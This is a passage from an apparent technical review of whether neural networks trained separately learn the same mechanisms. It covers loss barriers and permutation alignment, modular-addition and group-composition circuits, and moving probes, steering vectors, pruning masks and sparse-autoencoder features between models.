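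2. An attribute that takes a complicated boundary to read makes units switch on and off at different rates from a simple one. Two networks that use attributes of different complexity therefore can't have units that are active on the same inputs, in any order.

The first step is a strict form of the weak additivity condition that Zhou and colleagues used to explain successful averaging. It has an exception when the two networks use different units, as in the earlier four-unit example. Because the output weights are fixed, the blended network then returns exactly the blend of their outputs and fits the data perfectly, whatever the two mechanisms are. The theorem therefore holds only if both networks use all their units.

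An experiment with 512 hidden units supports both claims in this simple setting. One attribute was linearly separable, and the other was harder, with one class near −1 and 1 and the other near −2, 0 and 2 before scaling. Networks that used the same attribute could be linearly connected, though those that used the harder one needed their hidden units reordered first. Networks that used different attributes could not be linearly connected, even after reordering.

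### Barriers between networks with the same strategy

The first claim fails even for the theorem's own kind of network. Take one with three hidden units and another with the same weights but opposite signs, and ignore the factor 1/N:

f(x) = relu(2x₁) + relu(x₂ − x₁) + relu(−x₁ − x₂),
g(x) = relu(−2x₁) + relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₁ + x₂).

Because relu(z) − relu(−z) = z, the difference f − g equals 2x₁ + (x₂ − x₁) + (−x₁ − x₂), which is zero. The two networks give the same output on every input, so they have the same invariances. At (1, 0), both return 2. Averaging their weights gives a network that returns 1.5 there for four of the six orders of the units and 0 for the other two, so no reordering connects them linearly.

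Training could reach either network. If every input is as common as its negative and both have the same label, flipping the signs of all the starting weights flips the signs of the final weights, so the two outcomes are equally likely. Wider networks would offer many more ways to pair units, so the claim could still be roughly true at large width despite this example.

Real networks can also have barriers between them without obvious differences in strategy. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compared 50 transformers trained on a task from number theory. Pairs agreed on 99.2% of test predictions on average, and every pair agreed on at least 98.8%. Their solutions had the same broad structure, yet the barriers between them were large. A large barrier therefore wasn't a sign of a large difference in behaviour, although agreement on a test set doesn't prove that the transformers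 use identical steps.

Lubana and colleagues argued that symmetries other than permutation were unlikely to matter for networks trained with SGD, but their argument does not cover transformers trained with Adam. Theus and colleagues found that rotating the residual stream of such transformers removed or reduced barriers that remained after permutation. A barrier is therefore weak evidence that two networks use different mechanisms unless researchers have accounted for the architecture's other symmetries.

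Juneja and colleagues did not find clear clusters like BERT's among copies of RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but longer pretraining. The barriers between RoBERTa copies were nonetheless similar in size to those between BERT copies. RoBERTa also did better than BERT on HANS's lexical-overlap examples. The size of a barrier alone does not show that a network belongs to a cluster with a different strategy.

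### A test across languages

In *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*, Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026) tested whether larger networks trained for the same task in different languages are connected. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 models with 8 or 9 billion parameters using LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays fixed. They trained one adapter on 5,000 English examples of a task and another on 5,000 examples in a target language. They then measured performance in the target language along the line between the two adapters.

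For inference between sentences and for question answering, most lines were flat, and the English adapter did about as well as the other. In mathematics, only four combinations of model and language were suitable for the test, because elsewhere the target-language adapter was no better than the original model. None of the four met the criterion for connectivity:

| Model and language | Accuracy gained by the target-language adapter | Line from the English adapter to the target-language adapter |
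|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Bengali | 19.0 points | barrier |
| Qwen3, Thai | 10.8 points | barrier |
| Qwen3, Bengali | 29.6 points | steady rise |
| Qwen3, Swahili | 8.0 points | steady rise |

Lee and colleagues count a pair as connected only if accuracy doesn't dip along the line and the English adapter performs as well as the target-language one. The two pairs whose accuracy rises steadily fail this criterion because the English adapter is worse, but they have no barrier in the usual sense. The other two pairs have similar accuracy at both ends and a barrier between them, so they better test whether a barrier marks a different mechanism.

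The researchers then trained the early, middle, or final third of the English adapter's layers on 500 target-language examples. Training the early or middle layers connected most of the pairs, while training the final layers had little effect. The researchers infer that the English adapter lacked the ability to read the language and combine meanings, which earlier work associates with the early and middle layers. This is plausible, but the extra training also made the adapter's training data more similar to the target adapter's, and may have brought their weights closer. Separate tests of how each adapter solves the problems would be needed to show that the lower barriers reflected a change in mechanism.

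### Connected networks with different strategies

Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out a linear connection between dissimilar networks. In a simple example, two cues are always equal in the training data, x₁ = x₂, and one linear model returns x₁ while another returns x₂. Interpolating their weights gives a model that returns (1 − t)x₁ + t·x₂, which is correct whenever the cues agree, so there is no barrier. But when the cues disagree, as in (1, 0), the first model returns 1 and the second returns 0.

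They consider this unlikely in practice, because a network trained on data with several equally simple cues should learn to use all of them. But their argument does not cover networks that connect for other reasons. For example, the very wide networks in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* average well because their active units hardly overlap, which does not require a shared strategy.

Behaviour also varies within connected groups. In the larger MNLI group, HANS accuracy averaged 30.1%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Training BERT's output layer before fine-tuning the whole network greatly reduced the convexity gaps and eliminated the clusters, but changed HANS accuracy only slightly. Juneja and colleagues suggest that this method may work better partly because it avoids certain low-loss regions. However, the small change in HANS accuracy suggests that the absence of clusters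 doesn't guarantee a better strategy.

A flat loss along the line between two networks is least informative when the networks have barely moved apart. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) makes this point about copies of CLIP, a model of images and text, fine-tuned on different sets of very few examples. The copies trained with SGD were linearly connected, and on one dataset the best point on the line between them had a test loss about 0.069 lower than the better copy. The copies were therefore not the same network, but the lower loss doesn't show whether they used the same cues.

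### Which loss to measure along the line

The loss along a line between two models can be flat on one kind of test data but not on another. Lubana and colleagues therefore defined mechanistic connectivity, which requires low loss along the path on the original data and on every altered version of it. In the example with two equal cues, the loss along the line is low on the original data but not on every altered version.

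*Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of model merging, applied a similar check to a specialist skill by comparing two fine-tuning seeds of a decision-making model that had been trained with randomized names. General accuracy had no detectable barrier (0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 0.8). Accuracy on examples with swapped names stayed between 82.3% and 86.0%, with a barrier of 0.7 points (−0.4 to 1.9). The second measurement is better evidence that the two seeds share this skill, although it gives little information about how they perform it.

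The choice of test also matters for safety. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how far a language model's weights could move in random directions before its benchmark scores changed. In Llama and Qwen models, safe behaviour survived about as large a change as basic capabilities did. In Mistral, it survived a much smaller change, so moving the weights could alter safety while capability scores stayed flat. The paper tested random changes to single models, not lines between trained models, but safety could similarly change along a line with no capability barrier.

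Overall agreement between accurate networks can also be misleading, because they agree mostly on inputs that both classify correctly. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) instead measures how often two networks make the same mistakes, which is better evidence that they share a shortcut.

If researchers already have altered inputs that distinguish the possible strategies, they can run both networks on them and compare the answers without measuring a barrier. A barrier would be most useful when nobody knows which attributes to alter. Researchers could then use it to choose pairs of networks for closer study, as with the groups of BERT copies, but they would still have to find out how the networks differ.

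## Small tasks where the learned algorithm is known

Planting a cue in images lets researchers control what a network can use, but it doesn't show how the network uses it. For a few small mathematical tasks, researchers have worked out much of the computation from the trained weights, so they can compare the features of two networks directly instead of inferring a match from correlations or barriers. The most studied of these tasks is addition modulo a prime number.

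### Adding numbers on a circle

Addition modulo p gives the remainder of a + b after division by p, just as three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The network receives a and b as arbitrary symbols and gives each of the p possible answers a score. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered small transformers that had learned this task and found that they turn addition into rotation about a circle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/p. The method has three steps:

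1. Represent a as the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, and b as (cos wb, sin wb).
2. Combine the two points into (cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b)), using identities such as cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb.
3. Give each candidate answer c the score cos w(a + b − c).

The score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other candidate, whichever k the network uses. With a single frequency, though, the margin can be tiny. For p = 113 and k = 1, the numbers next to the correct answer score 0.998. Adding the scores from several frequencies widens the margin, because they all peak together only at the correct answer. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues found three to eight frequencies in their transformers. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure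 in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that recurrent networks, which read their inputs one at a time, use the same method with six to eight frequencies.

### Two seeds with different frequencies

Suppose p = 5, and one network uses frequency 1 while another uses frequency 2. The table gives each candidate's score by its distance from the correct answer, counting upwards modulo 5.

| Distance from the correct answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
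|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Frequency 2 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

Both networks follow the same three steps and always choose the correct answer. Only their scores for wrong answers differ. In real networks this difference can be large. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the scores of networks trained from different seeds on addition modulo 31 had a correlation of only 0.446.

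The hidden units have even less in common. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained networks with one hidden layer and found that each unit settles on one frequency. Its incoming weight from the number n is proportional to cos(wn + φ), where the phase φ varies from unit to unit, and its outgoing weight is proportional to cos(wn + 2φ). If the nonlinearity is squaring, which He and colleagues used for their analysis, the unit's activation is

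(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B),

with A = wa + φ and B = wb + φ. Apart from the constant, every term is a wave over the table of all p² input pairs. None of the waves of a frequency-1 unit appears in a frequency-2 unit, and different waves are uncorrelated over the full table. Every unit in one network therefore has a correlation of exactly zero with every unit in the other. No permutation can pair them, no linear map can predict one layer from the other, and the CKA between the layers is zero.

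In *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026), the five strongest frequencies varied between six transformers trained from different seeds on addition modulo 113. With relu instead of squaring, there would be some correlation between units with different frequencies, because relu adds multiples of each frequency, but most of the correlations would probably be small.

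The two networks in the p = 5 example are still exactly related. Doubling every number modulo 5 turns the frequency-1 network into the frequency-2 network, since cos(2π · 2a/5) is the frequency-1 wave evaluated at 2a. This relabelling preserves addition because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). McCracken and colleagues used such relabellings to show that units with different frequencies have the same shape. But the relabelling is a symmetry of the task, and permutation alignment uses only symmetries of the network, so it must leave the inputs and outputs as they are.

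### Which frequencies win

He and colleagues traced the choice of frequency to the starting weights. A unit's random initial weights contain every frequency. When these weights are small, the magnitudes of all the frequencies grow side by side during training, each growing faster as it gets larger. The frequency that comes to dominate usually starts with a large magnitude and an outgoing phase already close to twice its incoming phase. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) adds that weight decay sets a threshold that a frequency must cross to survive. The order of the training examples matters too. In *The Order Is The Message* (2026), a network that saw its examples in one fixed random order picked up frequencies from that order.

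The frequencies a network learns are therefore as arbitrary as the numbering of its units, but this matters less when the network has enough units. A network of 512 units that He and colleagues trained on addition modulo 23 learned all 11 possible frequencies, with phases spread almost evenly. Two such networks should have many closely matching units. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer learn every frequency if each number has its own input, but far fewer if the network also learns an embedding (a list of numbers for each symbol) or has more hidden layers. Whether a permutation can pair the units of two seeds therefore depends on details of the architecture, even though the method is the same.

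### What a barrier test might show

No published study appears to measure loss barriers between modular-addition networks after reordering their units. In the closest study, *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) independently trained pairs of transformers on addition modulo 97 and searched for a low-loss path between the two networks in each pair. Along the path they found, accuracy never fell below 99.85%, and ten repetitions gave similar results. They did not reorder any units, and they warn against confusing such paths with linear connectivity.

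In *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, Truong (2026) took two partly trained transformers from different seeds, replaced the direction of one network's weight vector with the other's, kept the original length, and continued training. In all ten pairs trained on modular addition, the final mix of frequencies resembled that of the network that the direction came from. A random direction at the same angle did not have this effect. When Truong moved the direction gradually from one network's to the other's, the outcome switched abruptly, with an average of 82–88% of the change occurring in a single step. Truong left the units in their original order and trained each blend further, so these experiments do not measure the loss barrier between the two networks.

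A calculation with the squaring network suggests that a barrier would be hard to interpret anyway. Let network A have M units with frequency k and evenly spread phases. Adding up their contributions gives the score

f_A = M · cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos w(a + b − c),

which is highest at the correct answer when p is odd. Let network B be the same with another frequency. Write u_A and u_B for the weighted sums of two paired units, and v_A and v_B for their outgoing weights. The averaged unit contributes

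⅛ (v_A + v_B)(u_A² + u_B² + 2u_A u_B).

If the phases of paired units are unrelated, the cross terms cancel when summed over many units. Only v_A u_A² and v_B u_B² remain, so the averaged network returns (f_A + f_B)/8. Its output is correct on every input, though less confident than the originals. Two networks with no matching units can therefore average into an accurate one, as the very wide image classifiers of Ito and colleagues did. Real networks with ReLU and a few hundred units would meet these conditions only roughly.

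### Group composition

Modular addition belongs to a larger family of tasks called group operations. A group is a set whose elements can be combined in pairs to give another element of the set. For example, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) trained networks to predict the combination ab from a and b, for seven groups with four seeds each.

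They proposed that all the networks use one algorithm based on representations. In this mathematical sense, a representation ρ assigns a matrix to every element so that multiplying matrices mirrors combining elements: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them in its hidden layer, and gives each candidate c the score

trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹,

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace is highest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens at c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations by the angle wa, and the score is 2 cos w(a + b − c). Each frequency is therefore one representation.

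To check this account, they analyzed a network trained on rearrangements of five objects. Of its 128 hidden units, 119 used a four-dimensional representation called "standard", 7 used the one-dimensional "sign" representation (which records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps), and 2 were never active. Removing the part of the hidden layer that held ρ(ab) for the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

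Over 50 seeds on the same group, most networks learned two representations, usually sign and standard. Others learned a second four-dimensional representation or one of two five-dimensional ones, and none learned the six-dimensional one. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two claims:

- Strong universality holds that networks trained in similar ways all develop the same features and circuits.
- Weak universality holds that common principles govern all the networks, but each network implements them with a somewhat arbitrary choice of features and circuits.

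They concluded that their results support weak universality and count against strong universality. Permutation alignment mostly tests something close to the strong claim, so weak universality could still hold when a match fails. However, the representations a network learns are not chosen uniformly at random. Many pairs of seeds would share the sign and standard representations, so their units might partly match.

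Even for a small task with an exact answer, researchers have not settled which algorithm networks learn or what counts as "the same algorithm." *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) describes networks trained on the same kind of task in terms of cosets, sets such as all the rearrangements that move object 1 to position 3. McCracken and colleagues regard that work as refuting the claim that the representation algorithm is universal. In both accounts, the mix of features varies with the seed. In the coset account, every network has a few sign units and at least a few units for rearrangements that keep one object fixed, but many networks also use other subgroups, sometimes with only one or two units each.

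### The clock and the pizza

A sharper challenge to universality came from Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and argued that some use the method above, which they call the clock, while others use a different one, the pizza. Both place the numbers on a circle. The pizza method then averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates:

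½(E_a + E_b) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is near. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs. The method works poorly when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, but the sums are 8 and 10.

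| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Score of candidate c | cos w(a + b − c) | \|cos(w(a − b)/2)\| · cos w(a + b − c) |
| Operation needed | multiplication | absolute value |
| Gradient symmetry in an example network | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance in the same network | 0.85 | 0.17 |

Gradient symmetry measures how similarly the scores respond to small changes in the two inputs, a and b. Distance irrelevance is low when the score of the correct answer depends on the gap between a and b. In the example pizza network, which had fixed, uniform attention, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the scores from a single circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

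Zhong and colleagues then varied how much the attention layer could depend on its input. Networks with little variable attention mostly used the pizza algorithm, and those with more used the clock algorithm. The boundary between the two was fairly sharp and moved as the networks became wider. Some networks may have combined the two algorithms. These results cover only networks whose embeddings form nearly perfect circles, which were about 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6–12% of those with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left the rest for future study.

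### One abstract algorithm or several

McCracken and colleagues argue that all these networks use the same abstract algorithm, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 after division by 7 and 10 after division by 13 is 10. A prime modulus p can't be split into smaller factors like 7 and 13, so the networks use an approximate version. Each unit responds when the answer lies in a group of numbers that are close together on its frequency's circle, and the answer is the number that lies in the active units' groups at every frequency. They proved that a number of frequencies proportional to log p is enough for a good margin. In clock, pizza and attention-free networks, the number of frequencies closely followed logarithmic curves.

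They compare the situation to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of links, which programmers can implement with different data structures. If such details are ignored, the clock and the pizza could be two implementations of one algorithm.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the clock as originally described does not arise in practice. They downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' networks, one of each kind, and examined all the units with a given frequency together. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in the units' weighted sums. The input pairs filled a disc, as averaging predicts, whereas a clock would have put them on the rim. A network that received the embeddings of a and b side by side, rather than added together, formed a doughnut-shaped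 surface.

This is good evidence that the first hidden layers of the two networks are alike, but it does not by itself explain why one network's scores depend much more on the gap between a and b than the other's. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a similar dependence in the summed activations of the clock network's units, but the network never computes that sum. The two networks can share their early steps and differ in how their later weights use the results.

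The abstract account also makes universality easier to satisfy. It supports a loose form of "same computation", one of the five meanings of "the same features". In this form, networks share a template but may differ in their frequencies, phases and number of units. That would help a researcher know what to look for in a new network, but not which unit to examine.

### How far the results carry over to natural data

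Modular addition shows that networks can use the same method without having matching units, so failed matches elsewhere don't prove that the methods differ. One clear case is enough to establish this, even if the task doesn't resemble natural data. This one case doesn't show how often the same method appears without matching units in larger networks.

These tasks may overstate how arbitrary features are. Relabelling turns one frequency into another without changing the task, so little in training favors any of them. Features of natural images and text are rarely so interchangeable. An edge detector cannot replace a face detector, and some words are far more common than others, whereas the small networks learn one task from pairs that are all equally common. Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test larger models on practical tasks.

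By contrast, *Convergent Evolution* (2026) cites evidence that the number embeddings of pretrained language models also break down into periodic components. In its own experiments with models trained from scratch on addition, how numbers were split into tokens determined whether this structure appeared. When each number was a single token, several strategies could work, and the representation depended on the optimizer. So ordinary arithmetic, like the toy task, can be learned in more than one way. The paper also reports that models with similar representations of numbers can differ fundamentally in function, the reverse of the different-frequencies example.

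It is also unclear whether larger networks agree more. Wider networks with one hidden layer learn every frequency, which suggests that larger models should, but Dravid and colleagues found that the share of matching units falls as language models grow. The network of He and colleagues had enough spare units to learn all 11 features, but a language model has far more features to learn and may never have enough units to spare.

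## Carrying interpretability findings from one network to another

A researcher who has explained part of one network would like to reuse the explanation for another. How much of it carries over depends on how the two networks correspond.

| Correspondence | What it carries | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation of units | labels of single units, and pruning masks (lists of the connections to keep) | whether paired units respond alike on other inputs |
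| Linear map between two layers | directions that detect a concept or change behaviour | whether the direction has the same effect in the second network |
| Shared dictionary | named features | whether both networks use the feature in the same way |

Matching features between two networks does not show that they share a circuit, because a circuit also includes the weights between features. Suppose that two image classifiers each have a unit for whiskers, one for pointed ears and one for cats, and that nearly every picture with whiskers also has pointed ears. The cat unit takes its input from the whisker unit in the first network and from the ear unit in the second. A permutation can match all three units across the networks with correlations close to 1, but switching off the whisker unit would stop the cat unit from activating only in the first network.

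### One order of units for a whole training run

Sharma and colleagues trained pairs of VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. At the end of training, they reordered one network's units to best match the other's, then applied the same order to earlier checkpoints. Without reordering, the error barrier between the trained networks was about 70%. With the final order, it was 3–8% at every stage of training. This suggests that units matched at the end of training also correspond earlier, so researchers could follow a labelled unit and its counterpart back through both training runs.

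The earliest checkpoints are the weakest part of this evidence, because an untrained network already misclassifies about nine images in ten and averaging can hardly make it worse. The later checkpoints are more convincing. Weight matching applied to the checkpoints themselves did not align the networks before about epoch 80, although the permutation found at the end of training aligned them well. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no good permutation exists, and Ainsworth and colleagues may have missed one when they found none early in training.

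The same order also worked for related networks. Sharma and colleagues copied each network partway through training and trained the copies on different batches. If the copies were made after about five epochs, those from the same parent were linearly connected, and the order that aligned the parents also aligned their copies. A researcher who continues training from a late enough checkpoint may therefore not need to match the units again.

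### Reusing a pruning mask

Iterative magnitude pruning removes connections from a network in rounds. In each round, researchers train the network, delete the 20% of remaining weights closest to zero, reset the others to their values from early in training, and train again. After i rounds, a fraction 0.8^i of the weights remains. The resulting mask is a table for each layer, with a one for each weight kept and a zero for each weight deleted, and a researcher can reorder it in the same way as the weights. If the mask has a one for the connection from unit 3 to unit 8 in network A, the reordered mask has a one for the connection between their counterparts in network B.

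Sharma and colleagues found that A's mask worked in B after reordering. B matched the unpruned network's accuracy for up to 12 rounds of pruning, after which about 7% of the weights remained. Without reordering, B was less accurate than the unpruned network at every level of pruning. A stricter baseline deletes the same share of B's own smallest weights in one step, using no information from A. The transferred mask kept full accuracy at higher levels of pruning than this baseline, so it contained useful information about B.

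Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, ran a similar test on more networks. The table shows test accuracy with 90% of the weights deleted and the rest reset to their values at epoch 25. The last column gives the share of the gap between the second and third columns that reordering closed.

| Network and dataset | A's mask in A | A's mask in B, not reordered | A's mask in B, reordered | Gap closed |
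|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 89.8% | 90.8% | 86% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.4% | 88.8% | 90.0% | 45% |
| ResNet-20, 16 times normal width, CIFAR-10 | 96.2% | 95.7% | 96.1% | 85% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 65.2% | 59.4% | 61.3% | 33% |
| ResNet-20, 16 times normal width, CIFAR-100 | 82.1% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 43% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 70.7% | 64.8% | 66.4% | 27% |

Reordering helped in every row, but on ImageNet most of the gap remained. Adnan and colleagues suspect that the matching was inaccurate there because it used only a small part of the training images. The benefit also depended on letting B train for a while before pruning. When ResNet-20 started from its random weights, the reordered mask gave 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the mask in its original order gave 88.5%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

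A transferred mask doesn't make two networks behave alike. Adnan and colleagues trained five ResNet-20 networks from different starting weights, each with its own reordering of network A's mask. These networks disagreed on 10.7% of CIFAR-10 test images, while five networks trained with A's mask and A's early weights disagreed on 3.5%. The networks learn new weights for the connections that remain, so the mask only shows where useful connections can go. That is some evidence of shared structure between pairs of units, but a researcher could not tell from the mask what the connections compute.

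### Moving directions with a linear map

A probe is a direction w in a layer's activation space, and its dot product with the activations h indicates whether a concept is present. A steering vector is a direction δ that researchers add to the activations to change the network's behaviour. To move either from model A to model B, they first fit a linear map with a constant term on ordinary text:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b.

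A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the constant cancels and its counterpart in B is Mδ. A probe needs a map in the opposite direction, h_A ≈ N h_B + c, because it has to score B's activations. Substituting gives

w · h_A ≈ (Nᵀw) · h_B + w · c,

so the probe for B is Nᵀw. The two rules generally give different directions, unless the map is a rotation.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, proposed that linear maps can convert activations between models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer. They suggest that each model's activations are sums of features from a universal set, compressed into the model's dimensions, and that such a map can exist if both models activate the same features equally strongly. They used these maps to steer larger models with vectors from smaller ones. In one example, a vector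 from Gemma-2B made Gemma-9B mention dogs when continuing an unrelated text. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that steering vectors transferred from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion had similar effects to the originals in most cases.

Superposition can prevent an exact transfer, because a linear map can't always recover features that a smaller space has merged. In the earlier example, A stores c₁ − c₂ and c₃ − c₄, and B stores c₁ − c₃ and c₂ − c₄. The direction for c₁ in A is (1, 0). The best linear map from A to B for inputs with one feature at a time turns it into (½, −½), which in B represents half of c₁ plus half of c₄. A researcher who steered B with this vector would promote c₄, an unrelated feature, along with c₁.

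Results from real models vary a good deal between concepts. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps between a smaller and a larger model in each of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. They checked the maps by stitching the smaller model's early layers to the larger model's later ones. For GPT-2, the combined model's loss was 3.08, about the same as the smaller model's (3.07) but worse than the larger one's (2.77). For Gemma, the combined loss was 3.28, well above both originals (2.52 and 2.36).

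Probes moved from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M did much better than chance on most of eight classification datasets without retraining. Steering vectors, computed as the difference between average activations on English and on another language, were used to change the language of Gemma's replies. The moved vectors worked on average, but for each language the vector either did about as well as the larger model's own or hardly worked at all. They tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

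### Reading a concept transfers better than changing it

The models in these tests came from the same family and shared much of their training data. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared three models from different families, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and mapped each one to each of the others. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts without labels for the concepts, which were truthfulness, sentiment and "unknown", meaning that the model would not answer a question correctly.

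Probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Steering vectors were scored by how much they changed the model's answers, with each vector's strength set so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

| | Truthfulness and sentiment | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
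| Moved probe, share of the target's above-chance AUROC | 81–91% | 89–96% |
| Moved steering vector, share of the target's own steering effect | 44–93% | 30–79% |

For truthfulness and sentiment, the probe kept more of its performance than the steering vector in 11 of 12 cases. The comparison is less clear because the targets' own probes were close to perfect, with an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, and a probe that keeps 86% of the above-chance part of 0.97 still scores 0.90. On a scale that spreads out high scores, the transferred probes kept 65–79% and did better than steering in 9 of 12 cases. By the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance for calling a concept shared, nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive, and they describe the result as a tendency. Part of the steering loss may come from the maps, which explained 48–70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13–47% on texts about the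 concepts.

Even within one model, the best direction for detecting a concept was not the best for changing it. For truthfulness, moving activations along the best probe's direction changed the answers only 21–64% as much as moving them along the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. A probe can succeed by using anything correlated with the concept, so a successful transfer may show only that both models separate the same examples, much as a network trained on colours can be stitched into one trained on shapes. A successful transfer is good evidence that a researcher can monitor the concept in the second model, but weaker evidence that the second model uses it.

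### Moving dictionary features

A sparse autoencoder can also be transferred between models. Chen, Merullo and colleagues translated a larger model's activations into a smaller model's space, applied the smaller model's autoencoder there, and translated the result back. Because every step outside the nonlinearity is linear, the steps combine into a new autoencoder for the larger model, in which each feature keeps its original label. This avoids matching two separately trained dictionaries, which would differ even if both were trained on the same model.

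The dictionaries moved from the smaller model were better than random ones but clearly worse than dictionaries trained on the larger model. For Gemma, they left up to 42% of the variance unexplained. One reason is that a moved dictionary can detect features only in a subspace with as many dimensions as the smaller model's layer. The moved dictionaries were more useful as starting points for further training. On Pythia-160M, training from one reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than training from scratch. Features also ended closer to their starting directions, but training still changed them, so their labels from the smaller model would need checking.

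Chen, Merullo and colleagues tested which kinds of feature transfer reliably by having a language model rewrite sentences with the same grammar but different content, so that a list of fruit might become a list of pets. They called a feature structural if it was active on every version of a sentence and semantic otherwise. They then compared each GPT-2 feature's contribution to next-word predictions before and after transfer. Structural features mostly transferred well, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or badly. The researchers suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions for more specific meanings. If so, a name such as "plural noun" is safer to carry over than the name of a narrow topic.

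### Whether circuits recur

Testing a circuit requires removing a connection and measuring the effect on the next component. Chen, Merullo and colleagues did this for a feature in GPT-2 small that makes an attention head look at the marker at the start of the text, effectively switching the head off. They moved the feature to GPT-2 medium, removed its contribution to the input of later heads, and found a head that then paid less attention to the marker, as in the smaller model. This is fairly weak evidence that the feature's role carried over, since a model of this size has hundreds of heads and one might respond as expected by chance. The moved feature also had the opposite effect in GPT-2 medium, helping to activate attention. It seems to have kept a role from the smaller model and gained another, so a circuit diagram copied from GPT-2 small would have been incomplete.

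Two other features, which mostly write to directions with little influence on which word the model predicts, kept that property after they were moved. This supports the view that particular features have the same function in both networks, but it doesn't test a computation that takes several steps.

The clearest evidence across different seeds comes from Chughtai and colleagues' group-composition tasks, where the networks shared a general algorithm but not always the representations it used. Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that units keep their counterparts within a single training run, but this can happen before either unit has its final function. Researchers would have to repeat the intervention at several checkpoints to find out when a circuit forms.

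### Using alignment without interpreting the units

Permutation alignment can be useful even when nobody labels a unit. Guan (2026) used it in *Latent States in Neural Networks* to study how data change over time. One dataset contained Reddit posts labelled by type of misinformation, split into 35 periods of 60 days, and the other contained Yelp reviews, split into 56 periods of 90 days. For every period, Guan trained ten classifiers with different seeds. Each had one hidden layer and took fixed features from larger pretrained models as input.

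Before alignment, the weights grouped by seed, but after Guan reordered the units, the weights grouped by period and traced a path through time. Guan then used a hidden Markov model to divide the path into phases, 11 for Reddit and 15 for Yelp. Classifiers' F1 scores were higher on periods from their own phase than on other periods, by 0.109 for Reddit and 0.018 for Yelp.

Most of that advantage did not require the weights. Cutting the timeline into the same number of equal pieces gave 0.104 and 0.017. Differences in label frequencies also predicted performance better than distances between the weights did. Some advantage remained after Guan accounted for label frequencies and time, but on Yelp it was very small.

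This use of alignment can work even if many paired units differ, because the reordering only has to remove enough of the arbitrary numbering for an effect of the data to show. The three directions that Guan kept accounted for only about 11% of the variation in the weights. Carrying a label for a single unit from one network to another requires a much closer match between the paired units.

### Checks before trusting a transferred finding

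The failures above suggest some tests for a moved label, direction or feature:

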